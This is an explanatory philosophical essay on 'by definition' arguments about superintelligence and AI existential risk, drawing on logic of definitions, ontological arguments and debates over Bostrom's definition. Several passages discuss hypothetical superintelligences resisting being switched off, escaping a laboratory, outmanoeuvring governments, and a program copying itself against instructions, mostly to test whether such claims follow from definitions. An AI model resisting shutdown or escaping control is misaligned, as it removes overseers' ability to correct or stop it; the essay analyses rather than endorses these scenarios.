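# Arguments "by definition" about AI risk, and what justifies a definition of superintelligence

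## What is a "by definition" argument about AI risk?

A by-definition argument supports a claim about the world by appealing to what a term means. In the debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), the term is usually "intelligence" or "superintelligence", and the claim is usually a forecast, such as that a very capable machine would escape human control or that no machine will ever be intelligent enough to threaten anyone. People argue this way whether they think the danger is great or small.

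AI risk here means existential risk, the risk that AI will wipe out the human species or bring down its civilisation. Much of the case for this risk concerns machines that nobody has built yet, so writers have had to specify what sort of machine they mean. Many of them borrow their wording from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom "tentatively" defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually ...". Müller and Cannon (2021) quote this definition in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, their critique of the standard argument for AI risk. Bostrom left open how such an intellect would work and whether it would be conscious. His definition also doesn't cover what it would want or whether people could switch it off.

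Bostrom has also defined superintelligence in other ways, and what follows from the definition depends on the wording. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, required an intellect far superior to the best human brains in almost every field, "including scientific creativity, general wisdom, and social skills". Read literally, that makes a superintelligence wise by definition. Yet the same paper calls it perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as it can, so "general wisdom" cannot include the choice of sensible goals. The 2014 definition drops the list. Another passage in the 2014 book, quoted in Rudnick (2019), *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, compares a superintelligence with "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". This passage sets a higher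 standard than the 2014 definition (the best minds) but applies it to fewer domains (many instead of virtually all).

### Kinds of definition

Whether a definition can be wrong depends on its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes several purposes, three of which are common in arguments about AI.

A stipulative definition assigns a meaning to a term without claiming to match earlier usage. For example, a car-hire contract may stipulate that "day" means any twenty-four hours from the moment the customer collects the keys. The customer can dislike the clause but cannot refute it by pointing out that days begin at midnight. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy invents the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. It is then certain, without examining any raimexes, that they are rational, and this would remain certain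 even if none existed.

A descriptive definition is meant to report how people already use a term, and it fails if it does not fit that use. Defining a chair as a seat with four legs is a mistake, because some office chairs stand on a single column. A definition may have no actual counterexamples, or more strictly no possible ones, or most strictly it may also capture the sense of the word. "The first President of the United States" picks out only George Washington, but someone else could have won the office, so the description passes only the first of these tests. "Superintelligence" has a much shorter history of use than "intelligence", so there is less existing usage to check a descriptive definition of it against.

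An explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term, replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that serves a stated purpose. For example, a law that defines an adult as anyone aged eighteen or over keeps the clear cases, counting forty-year-olds as adults and excluding toddlers, and draws a line where ordinary usage has none. The textbook example comes from set theory, where mathematicians define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. They need ⟨x, y⟩ and ⟨u, v⟩ to be identical exactly when x = u and y = v, and this definition guarantees that. It also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which nobody ever meant by "pair", but this does no harm because the definition still serves its purpose. Bostrom's definition reads most naturally as an explication. It keeps the core idea of outclassing people intellectually, and he sets aside questions about consciousness because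 his subject is the causes and consequences of superintelligence.

All three kinds of definition concern words. An older aim is to say what a thing is, and John Locke's example was gold. A lexicographer studies how people use the word "gold" and defines it as something like "a heavy, yellow, malleable metal", which philosophers call a nominal definition. A chemist can give what they call a real definition by studying the metal itself and describing its atoms.

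The two are easy to confuse, and the confusion plays a part in disputes about AI. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Catholic World Report, 2026), the philosopher Edward Feser imagines a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and then announces that his find meets the definition. Pyrite would meet it too. Feser is criticising an article in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors, who argue that AI already has human-level intelligence. They start by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Feser objects that a mere simulation would satisfy that definition, so it cannot settle whether the real thing is present. His objection works if intelligence, like gold, has a hidden nature behind the outward signs. Chen and his colleagues hold that intelligence is a functional property that different materials can realise,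 and on that view competent performance is much more than an outward sign. The miner's mistake is plain because chemists have already found out what gold is, whereas nobody has found out what intelligence is to both sides' satisfaction.

### The three parts of the argument

People in this debate often make claims like "A superintelligence would outwit any human attempt to stop it." This can be read as a statement about what "superintelligence" means. When it is used as a reason to expect trouble, the full argument needs three parts to reach its conclusion.

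1. *Definition.* A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.
2. *Existence premise.* Someone will build a superintelligence.
3. *Linking premise.* Any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest would outwit any human attempt to stop it.
4. *Conclusion.* Someone will build a machine that would outwit any human attempt to stop it.

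An existence premise is a claim that something fits the definition, or will fit it. A linking premise is an empirical claim that whatever fits the definition also has some property the definition doesn't include. Writers often run the two together. Müller and Cannon summarise one half of the standard case for AI risk as the claim that superintelligent AI "is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control". The first clause is an existence premise and the second is a linking premise. TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala state the linking premise even more briefly in a wiki entry. They quote an early version of Bostrom's definition and soon add that a superintelligence is likely to be beyond human control "given its intelligence".

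In the example sentence, "a superintelligence" introduces only the definition. The word "would" shows that the existence premise is missing, because the sentence describes what a superintelligence would do if there were one. A person could accept the sentence while believing that nobody will ever build one.

"Outwit" is closest to the definition. Outwitting people is a cognitive task, and an intellect far better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is probably better at this one. The definition doesn't guarantee this, because "virtually all" allows exceptions and strategy could be one of them.

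The phrase "any human attempt" relies on the linking premise, because being much better at something doesn't guarantee winning. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where a superintelligence could play perfectly and still not beat a competent human within the rules, though it might find ways to sabotage its opponent outside them. The word "human" is also ambiguous. The definition is most naturally read as comparing the machine with individual humans, but an attempt to stop it might come from a government with an army and computers of its own. Bostrom distinguished the two comparisons in 2003, when he wrote that a superintelligence would be much better at research than any human, but only "possibly better even than all humans taken together".

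"To stop it" is a claim about events in the world as well as about intellect, so it requires two further things, the first of which is the means to act. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, quotes Bostrom's definition and points out that an intellect that can neither communicate nor move anything cannot affect human lives, however clever it is. On his account, all the danger lies in what the intellect is connected to. He notes that snakes, with their tiny brains, bite about five million people a year and kill a hundred thousand. Sotos concludes that superintelligence is at most a secondary concern, but that conclusion needs much more support, since people might well connect such a machine to everything. He does show that the step from intellect to effects in the world is a separate claim, and that its truth depends on what the machine is connected to and can access.

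The other requirement is a motive, because a machine that does not mind being switched off will not resist. An online explainer, *AI control problem* (2020), is unusually explicit about this condition. It says that if a superintelligence "decides to resist", it would "(again, by definition)" be smart enough to outwit its programmers, provided that the playing field is otherwise level and the programmers have taken no precautions. With those conditions, the claim stays close to what the definition can support. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* argues that switching the machine off will not work, because a superintelligence "will already have thought of that possibility" and acted to prevent it. It is fair to infer from a superintelligence's intellectual superiority that it would think of the off switch, since Alan Turing, whom the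 essay quotes, thought of it too. But the claim that it would have acted assumes means and a motive. The essay does offer a motive, based on the machine's goals, but that motive is not part of the definition.

A linking premise may still be true, and some writers argue for theirs openly. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) defines a superintelligence as a mind much more intelligent than any human, then argues by analogy that people keep lions in zoos even though lions are bigger, stronger and faster. It acknowledges that a lone human without tools would not last long among lions, but replies that a superintelligence would have all of human civilisation and technology to work with. It also considers locking the machine away, and answers that a machine with no influence on the world would be useless to its owners, while any cure for cancer they accepted from it would give it a way out. A reader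 can doubt the analogy, since lions did not design humans and never had the chance to inspect them first. If the whole case rested on the definition, there would be no such analogy to doubt.

Another approach is to include the feared property in the definition. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, describes artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". On that definition, military superiority over humans needs no linking premise. But the existence premise needs more support, because it now requires someone to build a machine that surpasses people at war, not just at thinking. The evidence cited in *The Problem*, that computers have overtaken people at Go and at predicting protein structures,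 supports the military part only indirectly. People can also associate extra properties with the word without stating them. Arbital says that to call something superintelligent "will usually imply that it has all the advanced-agent properties", but this describes how people use the word and is not evidence that the properties occur together.

### The same form on both sides

Here is the form in the hands of writers who agree about almost nothing else:

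- It would escape control by definition: "all superintelligent minds are, by definition, uncontrollable", writes Rudnick.
- It would be wise by definition: the capacity to tell better from worse is "definitional" of intelligence, according to *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a forum essay, and superintelligence is therefore "inherently wise".
- A machine cannot be intelligent by definition: intelligence relies on embodied experience and algorithms have no body, so no machine "is or ever will be" intelligent, in the words of Oxford University Press's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), a blog essay.

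People also make "by definition" arguments in informal writing. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, aidalahlou, asks why anyone expects a superintelligence to be evil when being better than humans at everything might, "by definition", include being better at morality. Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, fears billionaires more than machines, but says of a future superintelligence that "by definition, no one will have any idea what it can do".

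Each of the three listed arguments has a linking premise. Rudnick needs the claim that only an equal or greater intellect can limit what a superintelligence does. The hopeful argument needs the claim that a mind able to recognise what is good will act on it. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, treats this second claim as a matter for argument. He offers historical evidence for it, though the evidence is thin. Few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, which suggests that intellect and moral insight go together, but he mentions Werner Heisenberg as an exception. Against the claim, he argues that a system could know what morality requires and still have no reason, given the goal it already has, to exchange that goal for a better one. He is defending the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could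 go with more or less any final goal.

Unlike the others, the argument that machines cannot be intelligent does support its conclusion: its definition, together with the fact that algorithms have no bodies, implies that algorithms lack intelligence in the essay's sense. But this is reassuring only if nothing without such intelligence could do what people fear from a superintelligence, and the Oxford University Press essay itself grants that fast and complex computation "certainly harbors potential dangers". Feser, having charged Chen and his colleagues with begging the question, calls it a "simple and straightforward conceptual point" that AI only simulates intelligence, but a system that won every war game by simulating a strategist might still win a war.

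Other cases are harder to classify. In a 1965 passage that Müller and Cannon quote, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, then observed that designing machines is one of those activities. That such a machine would be better than people at designing machines does seem to follow from the definition. But logicians require that a proper definition not make anything provable, in the old vocabulary, that was not provable before, which seems to leave definitions very little role in a forecast. The question for every argument of this kind is therefore which steps a definition can supply and which need evidence.

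## Can a definition establish anything new about the world?

The standard answer in logic is no. A definition settles how people will use a word, but it doesn't let them prove anything new in their old vocabulary. If that is right, nobody can derive a forecast about machines from the meaning of "superintelligence" alone. Philosophers have challenged this answer, and some of their challenges have force, but none makes such a forecast better supported.

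### What logicians require of a definition

In *On Rigorous Definitions*, Belnap (1993) says that a definition should explain all of a word's meaning and do nothing else.

To explain a new word fully, a definition must let people rewrite any sentence containing it as an equivalent sentence in words they already had. Logicians call this requirement eliminability. For example, "Ann has a sibling" becomes "Ann has a brother or a sister". The requirement covers only an agreed range of contexts, because the same replacement doesn't work in "'sibling' has seven letters".

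If a definition is only to explain a new word, it must not let anyone prove a claim, stated without that word, that they could not prove before. This requirement is called conservativeness. Belnap's example is the claim that Euthyphro, a character in Plato, is pious. If nobody could prove this before "sibling" was defined, the definition should not make it provable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states both requirements formally. Let L be the original language and any axioms its users accept, and let L+ be L plus a new term and its definition.

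- *Conservativeness:* every formula of L that is provable in L+ is also provable in L.
- *Eliminability:* for every formula A of L+, there is a formula B of L such that A and B are provably equivalent in L+.

The axioms of L can be empirical claims as well as mathematical ones. If they include everything anyone knows about computers, conservativeness means that a definition adds nothing to what that knowledge already implies.

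Suppes (1991), in *Definition II*, illustrates eliminability with subtraction. If "x − y = z" means that x = y + z, then "if y ≠ 0 then x − y ≠ x" becomes "if y ≠ 0 then x ≠ y + x", which has no minus sign. Suppes also shows how easily a definition can imply something false about addition. Suppose a number x has the property R if and only if x + y = 0, with y left unspecified. If some number added to x gives zero, then x has R, but if x has R, then every number added to x gives zero. The definition therefore implies that if one number added to x gives zero, every number does.

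The same mistake is easy to make with the word "superhuman". Suppose we define a machine as superhuman at chess if and only if it beats y, without saying who y is. We could then call a machine superhuman because it beats one weak player, and conclude from the same definition that it beats the world champion.

### A worked example

Let S(x) mean that x greatly exceeds humans in every cognitive domain. Write C(d) for "d is a cognitive domain" and G(x, d) for "x greatly exceeds humans in d". A short derivation then goes like this:

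1. For every x, S(x) if and only if, for every d, if C(d) then G(x, d). (Definition)
2. C(chemistry). (Premise)
3. For every x, if S(x) then G(x, chemistry). (From 1 and 2)

Whatever greatly exceeds humans also exceeds them, so every S exceeds humans at chemistry. This sounds like a prediction about a machine. But S is eliminable, so anyone can put the definition back in its place:

4. For every x, if x greatly exceeds humans in every cognitive domain, then x greatly exceeds humans at chemistry.

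Anyone who accepts that chemistry is a cognitive domain could have proved line 4 before anyone coined S. Line 4 would also be true in a world without computers, where nothing is better than a human chemist at anything intellectual. Nothing in that world meets the condition after "if", so line 4 has no counterexample there. Since line 4 can be true when no S exists, it cannot imply that one does. I. J. Good's remark that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines has the same form, with machine design in place of chemistry.

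Even this small result needed a premise beyond the definition, namely that chemistry is a cognitive domain. That premise is open to dispute, because chemists also work with their hands, and a machine might reason very well about reactions but be unable to handle the equipment. Line 3 also depends on the word "every" and would not follow from Bostrom's "virtually all".

Suppose engineers built a machine and wanted to know whether it was an S. Chemistry is one of the domains on the list, so they would first have to test whether the machine was good at chemistry, or infer it from the machine's success in other domains. They could not call the machine an S and then deduce that it was good at chemistry. The inference from other domains may be a good one, but it rests on evidence that abilities in different domains tend to occur together.

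We can replace "superintelligence" with its definition at every step of a proof, however long, that some machine will escape human control. The result is a proof of the same conclusion from premises that don't contain the word. If those premises are unsupported, using the word made that harder to see.

### Why a name needs more than a predicate

The definition of S is legitimate even if nothing is S. Names are different, because in classical logic every name stands for something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a definition of a name is acceptable only if people can already prove that exactly one thing fits the description.

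Suppose someone writes, "Let Alpha be the first superintelligence." It follows that there is a superintelligence at some time or, in the old vocabulary, that something greatly exceeds humans in every cognitive domain. Nobody had proved this before the naming, so the definition is not conservative. The definition also assumes that only one machine comes first, which may be false. Two companies might switch on their machines in the same minute, or one company might start ten thousand copies at once. Both assumptions are easy to miss in ordinary prose. Someone who reads "The first superintelligence will have a decisive advantage" may question the advantage without noticing the assumption that there will be exactly one first superintelligence.

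Suppes gives a small mathematical example of the same fault. A theory has an operation ∘ and a single axiom, x ∘ (y ∘ z) = (x ∘ y) ∘ z. Someone then "defines" a constant e by the equation x ∘ e = x. This implies that there is an element e that leaves every x unchanged when combined with it. The axiom alone doesn't imply this, because addition on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on satisfies the axiom, but adding any of those numbers to another changes it.

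In the nineteenth century, Urbain Le Verrier introduced the name "Vulcan" for the planet responsible for certain astronomical anomalies. There was no such planet, and physicists later explained the anomalies with the theory of relativity. Belnap recommends treating this as two separate acts, an assertion that exactly one planet caused the anomalies and a definition of "Vulcan" as that planet. Le Verrier had reasons for the assertion, but it was false, and the definition could not have made it any more likely to be true.

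### Anselm's argument and its critics

Anselm of Canterbury tried in 1078 to prove that God exists from a description of God. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anselm* compares such arguments, which philosophers call ontological, with the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried". Anselm took God to be a being so great that nobody can conceive of a greater one. In outline, following the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, he reasoned as follows:

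1. Even a fool who denies that God exists understands this description, so the being exists at least in the fool's understanding.
2. Existing in reality as well is greater than existing in the understanding alone.
3. If the being existed in the understanding alone, the fool could therefore conceive of a greater one, namely the same being existing in reality.
4. But nobody can conceive of a greater one, so the being exists in reality.

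*In Behalf of the Fool* contains the monk Gaunilo's reply to Anselm on the fool's behalf, and Anselm's answer. Gaunilo describes a lost island more excellent than any other land. He understands the description, so the island exists in his understanding. If it existed only there, any real island would be more excellent, so it must exist in reality too. Gaunilo writes that if anyone offered him this proof, he would not know which of them was the greater fool.

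The island shows that something is wrong with Anselm's reasoning, and Gaunilo says the mistake is in the order of the steps. Anselm should first show that the greatest being exists, and only then infer from its greatness what else is true of it. Anselm answered that his reasoning works only for the greatest conceivable being. He argued that anything that can be conceived of but does not exist can be conceived of as having a beginning. The greatest conceivable being could have no beginning, so if anyone can conceive of it, it exists. This reply describes what such a being would have to be like, but does not give the reason Gaunilo had asked for to think that there is one.

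Kant made this point with a triangle in *The Impossibility of an Ontological Proof of the Existence of God*, a section of his *Critique of Pure Reason*. It is contradictory to accept that a triangle exists and deny that it has three angles. It is not contradictory to deny that any triangle exists, because that rejects the angles too. Similarly, a person who agrees that a machine is an S cannot consistently deny that it greatly exceeds humans at chemistry, but can consistently think that no S will ever exist.

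Kant's more famous objection is that "being" is not a real predicate, meaning that saying a thing exists adds nothing to the concept of it. A hundred real thalers (silver coins) contain no more coins than a hundred possible ones, although only the real ones add to Kant's wealth. Philosophers still dispute how widely this objection applies, and Proops (2013) argues that Kant aimed it exclusively at Leibniz. A critic of Anselm does not need it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if existence is a perfection and God by definition has every perfection, it follows only that God exists by definition. An atheist learns from this what the word "God" means, but gets no reason to think that anything fits the definition.

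The definition of "God" has the same fault as "Let Alpha be the first superintelligence". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions*, the definition does imply in classical logic that God exists, but it is legitimate only if exactly one being already fits the description. In logics that allow names that stand for nothing, the definition may well be legitimate, but it no longer implies that God exists.

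The twentieth century produced a stronger version, of which Alvin Plantinga's is the most influential. It concerns a being that exists necessarily if it exists at all, which philosophers put by saying that it exists in every possible world or in none. The argument needs two premises:

1. It is possible that God exists.
2. Necessarily, if God exists, then God exists necessarily.

By the first premise, God exists in some possible world. By the second, it is true in that world that God exists in every world. In S5, a widely used logic of possibility and necessity, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary (◇□p → □p). So God exists in every world, including this one.

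The logic is valid, and the definition can be written to supply the second premise, so the argument depends entirely on the first. Given the rest of the argument, that premise is as strong as the conclusion, though it looks modest. An opponent can begin instead with "It is possible that God does not exist", keep the second premise, and prove in the same logic that God's existence is impossible. At most one of the two starting points is true, and a neutral reader needs some further reason to prefer either. Kant had already warned that a concept can be free of contradiction without its object being possible.

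Nobody defines a superintelligence as a being that exists necessarily, so we can't infer that people will build one from the fact that they could. But if a writer makes "impossible to stop" part of the definition of "superintelligence", the claim that such a machine is possible likewise includes most of what the writer wanted to prove.

### Definitions that let too much through

The definition of S gave one condition that was both necessary and sufficient. Problems arise when a definition gives one condition for applying a word and a different one for what follows from applying it. Belnap imagines a gang member, Wordsmith, who introduces the word "noid" by announcing that everyone on the other side of Divider Street is a noid and that all noids are born losers. The gang can now prove that everyone across the street is a born loser, a claim that does not contain the word "noid". If they already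 believed this, the definition is conservative and harmless. If they didn't, Wordsmith has introduced a new claim, an insult, while appearing only to explain a word.

Writers on AI could do the same to argue that AI is dangerous or that it is safe. One might say that any system which outscores people on every available test is superintelligent, and that a superintelligence can outmanoeuvre any government. Another might say that anything which runs on algorithms is a mere tool, and that mere tools do only what their owners intend. Each writer is making a large claim about machines, even if we remove the defined term. The first is claiming that systems with top test scores can outmanoeuvre any government, and the second that algorithms never do anything their owners did not intend.

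The logician Arthur Prior took this kind of mismatch to its limit in 1960. Many logicians hold that rules of inference can define a word such as "and". From A and B together, one may infer "A and B", and from "A and B" one may infer A, and also B. Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules of its own:

- From A, one may infer "A tonk B".
- From "A tonk B", one may infer B.

The first rule lets us infer "snow is white tonk a superintelligence will exist by Friday" from "snow is white". The second then lets us infer "a superintelligence will exist by Friday". Since B can be any sentence, anyone who adopts tonk can prove anything, including that no superintelligence will ever exist. If rules alone could give a word its meaning and guarantee their own validity, we could not object to these proofs.

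Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that people may define a connective by its rules, but only against the background of what already follows from what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic* describes his proposal as identifying the existence of a connective with conservative extension, which means that its rules license no new inferences among sentences that lack it. On this view "and" exists, but tonk does not exist in ordinary logic, because its rules license an inference from any sentence to any other. Belnap also noticed that whether a connective exists depends on the background. Romero Rodríguez explains that using tonk to infer any sentence from any other requires a transitive notion of consequence, which lets people chain inferences together, and that tonk's rules could be compatible with other notions.

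*Talking with Tonkers* disputes the consensus that tonk refuted the view that any set of inference rules can fix a meaning and that rules which do so are automatically valid. If the paper is right, a community could use tonk and mean something by it. But its members could prove every forecast and its opposite, so their proof of a forecast about machines would tell an outsider nothing about what machines will do.

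### Do surprising theorems refute the strict view?

Mathematicians learn a great deal by introducing definitions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that definitions add nothing. In 1879 Gottlob Frege used four definitions to prove a theorem about sequences, and he later held that the proof extended his knowledge, although every step was purely logical. He thought that a fruitful definition draws boundaries nobody had drawn before.

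Frege was right that a proof of this kind can teach people something. Conservativeness limits what is provable, but people do not know everything they could prove. "There are infinitely many primes" is a discovery, and the concept of a prime number makes it much easier to find and to state. But it can also be stated without the word "prime", as "for every number, there is a larger one divisible only by 1 and itself", and it follows from arithmetic without the definition.

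Empirical subjects have fruitful definitions too. Epidemiologists define the reproduction number of a disease as the average number of people each case infects. With that concept, they can see at once from a table of who infected whom that an outbreak will grow. The forecast still depends on the table and on the assumption that people will keep behaving as they did. A good definition of superintelligence might likewise help researchers notice what their measurements already imply, but it cannot supply measurements they don't have.

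The neo-Fregeans, philosophers of mathematics who hope to base arithmetic on logic and definitions, count Hume's Principle as a definition even though it is clearly not conservative. The principle explains "the number of" by stating that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs if and only if the Fs and the Gs pair off one to one. When logicians add it to second-order logic, which allows generalisations about properties as well as things, they can derive arithmetic and prove, for any n, that at least n objects exist.

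Their critics reply with the Bad Company problem. George Boolos found another principle of the same kind that is consistent by itself but contradicts Hume's Principle, so definitions of this sort cannot all be acceptable. The dispute continues, but even if mathematicians can legitimately introduce numbers in this way, that would not help with forecasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes it as plain that nobody can make Mercury larger than Venus by stipulation, and a machine in a data centre is a physical object, as Mercury is.

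### Kripke's contingent truths

Saul Kripke raised a subtler difficulty. Suppose the police introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. They then know, without further investigation, that if exactly one man committed the murders, Jack the Ripper is that man. Yet this truth is contingent, meaning that it could have been false. The man who became the Ripper might have died in childhood, and someone else might have committed the murders. On Kripke's account, the name stands for the same person in every possible situation, while the description can pick out different people. So the police appear to know a contingent truth simply because they made a stipulation.

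If this reasoning works for murderers, it also applies to machines. Let "Alpha" name whichever machine is the first superintelligence, if exactly one is. Then anyone can know, without examining any computers, that if exactly one machine comes first, Alpha is the first superintelligence. This claim is also contingent, because a rival laboratory might have built a different superintelligence sooner.

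Kripke's example does refute the idea that stipulation yields only necessary truths. But the police don't learn from it who the Ripper is or where he lives, and the word "if" leaves open whether one man committed all the murders. The sentence about Alpha likewise leaves open when Alpha will appear, what it will do and whether it will exist at all. Without the "if", the stipulation becomes the faulty definition of a name discussed earlier.

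People can also introduce a name by pointing, as when someone says "let the insect on that branch be called 'Charlie'". The speaker can see the insect, so its existence is not in doubt. A company could do the same with a machine in its own building and announce that "superintelligence" means anything of that kind. This would establish the existence premise, but the company would still have to show that the machine exceeds humans at anything, because it defined the word by pointing to the machine and not by describing what the machine can do.

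### Quine's doubts about truth by meaning

In 1951 W. V. O. Quine attacked a long-standing distinction that the strict view seems to need, between analytic sentences, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic ones, whose truth also depends on how the world is. He argued that nobody had explained the difference without circular reasoning. He also argued that scientists test their beliefs together against experience, so when a prediction fails they can choose which belief to give up, including one they had regarded as true by definition. For example, the word "atom" comes from the Greek for "indivisible", but physicists kept using it after they found that atoms have parts and stopped treating indivisibility as part of its meaning.

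Quine allowed that a person can introduce a new symbol purely as an abbreviation, so his objection doesn't affect the derivation about S and chemistry. His doubts are about words already in use. Someone who says that intelligence includes wisdom or requires a body "by definition" implies that no discovery about machines could overturn the claim. If Quine is right, no claim is immune to revision, and the speaker has to defend this one like any other belief. That makes by-definition arguments weaker, because even the definition may need evidence.

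In *Proof-Normalisation and Truth by Definition*, Gabbay defends the idea that some sentences are true by definition against the objection that only the world makes things true. Even if he is right, a sentence such as "every superintelligence greatly exceeds humans in every cognitive domain" can be true by definition when no superintelligence exists.

Quine's argument poses a problem for sorting an argument about AI into a definition, an existence premise and a linking premise. Writers rarely mark where one ends and another begins, and scientists often introduce a word and make a claim with it at the same time, as Le Verrier did. Belnap concedes that even scientific English works this way, and that this may be what people mean when they advise giving up the distinction between analytic and synthetic. He thinks the advice is bad, because without the distinction nobody can tell an open assertion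 from a concealed one. Separating the three parts may be an idealisation, but people can still do it for a particular argument when it matters.

Philosophers have a systematic way to separate what a whole theory stipulates about a word from what it claims about the world, using what they call the Carnap sentence. Suppose a theory describes superintelligences as machines that outthink people, seek resources and resist being switched off. Its Carnap sentence is roughly, "If there are things of which all this is true, they are superintelligences." This fixes the use of the word without implying that any such things exist. It isn't a full definition, because it doesn't let people eliminate the word from every sentence. All the theory's factual content goes into a separate claim, that such machines exist or will exist. Someone who doubts that claim can still accept the Carnap sentence.

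## How can you tell whether the definition or the evidence carries the argument?

Writers often put a definition and a factual claim in the same sentence, as in "a superintelligence would escape, by definition". A reader can begin to separate them by crossing out "by definition" and looking for any other reason to believe the claim. In *Arguing “By Definition”*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) advises writers to drop the phrase altogether, at least outside mathematics. Yudkowsky is known mainly for his view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, but his essay is about reasoning in general, and the advice applies equally to people who agree with him about AI.

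### Socrates and the hemlock

Yudkowsky asks what justifies the prediction that a cup of hemlock will kill Socrates. We can see that Socrates has two arms, speaks Greek and uses tools. Creatures with these traits have so far had human biochemistry, and hemlock has killed such creatures before. We can therefore expect it to kill Socrates, although nobody has tried it on him. Philosophers call a concept projectible if it supports inferences of this kind. The prediction doesn't depend on how a dictionary defines "human". If a lexicographer redefined the word as "any featherless biped except Socrates", hemlock would be just as dangerous to Socrates.

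Now suppose someone has seen Socrates in the fields with herbalists, preparing an antidote. His being human is no longer the best guide to whether hemlock will kill him. We need to know what coniine, the poison in hemlock, does to the body and whether the antidote blocks it. Someone who replies that Socrates is human and that humans are mortal by definition is ignoring the antidote. That person is still using P(dies | human) instead of P(dies | human, took an antidote), which may be far lower. Yudkowsky compares this to insisting that a fair coin has a 50% chance of showing heads after seeing that it landed heads.

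Facts about a particular system can show whether an argument depends on a definition. Suppose a writer says that a superintelligence would escape from any laboratory, and an engineer answers that this machine has no network connection and can reply only "yes" or "no". The precautions may fail, but to show that, the writer has to describe how the machine could get round them, not just repeat that it is a superintelligence. Similarly, calling a program a mere tool gives no reason to ignore the fact that it copied itself to another computer against instructions.

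The inference about Socrates rests on the many people hemlock has killed. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so forecasters have to reason from other cases, such as human experts, animals and weaker programs, and a critic can ask how closely any of these resembles one. Their inference is therefore weaker than the one about Socrates, whether its conclusion is alarming or reassuring.

Yudkowsky also has a theory that people tend to say "by definition" just when someone has raised a doubt they would like to dismiss. Nobody needs to say that Hinduism is a religion by definition, he argues, because it obviously is one, but people do say it about atheism, which doesn't look much like the standard examples of religion. He admits that he has kept no statistics, and one reader reported having once said "Hinduism is, by definition, a religion" in an argument.

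The phrase "by definition" can also be used soundly. Another reader works with software teams that define "velocity" as the total of the original estimates for the features they finished in the last work period. Newcomers ask how much they should lower the velocity when a colleague goes on holiday. He tells them that velocity is by definition something they observe, so they can't choose it. Everyone on the team has accepted the definition, and he concludes only what follows from it. The phrase is therefore a reason to check an argument, but it doesn't show that the argument fails.

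### Do definitions keep an argument honest?

Frank Hirsch objected in the comments that Yudkowsky had blamed definitions for the bait-and-switch when they help to prevent it. In a bait-and-switch, a speaker wins agreement while using a word in one sense, then draws a conclusion using it in another. Hirsch argued that nobody can catch the switch without a definition, because an undefined key word is like a variable with no value. He proposed holding speakers to their exact definition when they reach their conclusion. A later commenter gave the example of a set of points on a plane, all equally far from a centre. The set is by definition a circle, and many theorems follow, but it doesn't follow that the points mark the boundary of a Wiccan ritual, which people also call a circle.

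Hirsch is right about this, and it is easy to apply his remedy of writing out the full definition where the word first appears and again in the conclusion. In the earlier example, a writer calls any machine with top test scores superintelligent and says that a superintelligence can outmanoeuvre any government. The writer uses the word consistently, but writing out the definition exposes the gap between scoring well on tests and outmanoeuvring governments.

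But consistency doesn't supply the missing evidence. Yudkowsky answered Hirsch by distinguishing problems of communication from inferences that one person could make alone. A lone observer could predict what hemlock will do to Socrates without defining "human". Two observers may need a definition to be sure they are discussing the same prediction, but the definition doesn't make the prediction more likely to be true.

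A mathematician in the same discussion warned that in a long argument, a speaker can put the flaw in an early definition, far from the controversial conclusion. Listeners feel pedantic if they object before they have heard the main idea, and by the end they have forgotten what they let pass. Rereading the definition after the conclusion helps, because by then it is clearer how much of the argument depends on it.

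### Barring the disputed word

Writing out a definition works only if there is one, and people often argue about words they cannot define. David Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a method for these cases. He begins with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. His friends disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. The friends agree about every movement of the man and the squirrel, so their dispute is merely verbal.

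Chalmers's method, with small changes of wording, is this:

1. Bar the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and whose truth would at least partly settle the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that. If there isn't, the dispute was probably about the word.

Two jurors who disagree about whether the defendant is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he held the knife. But if two astronomers disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, they may find that without the word "planet" they agree about its size, its orbit and every other fact about it.

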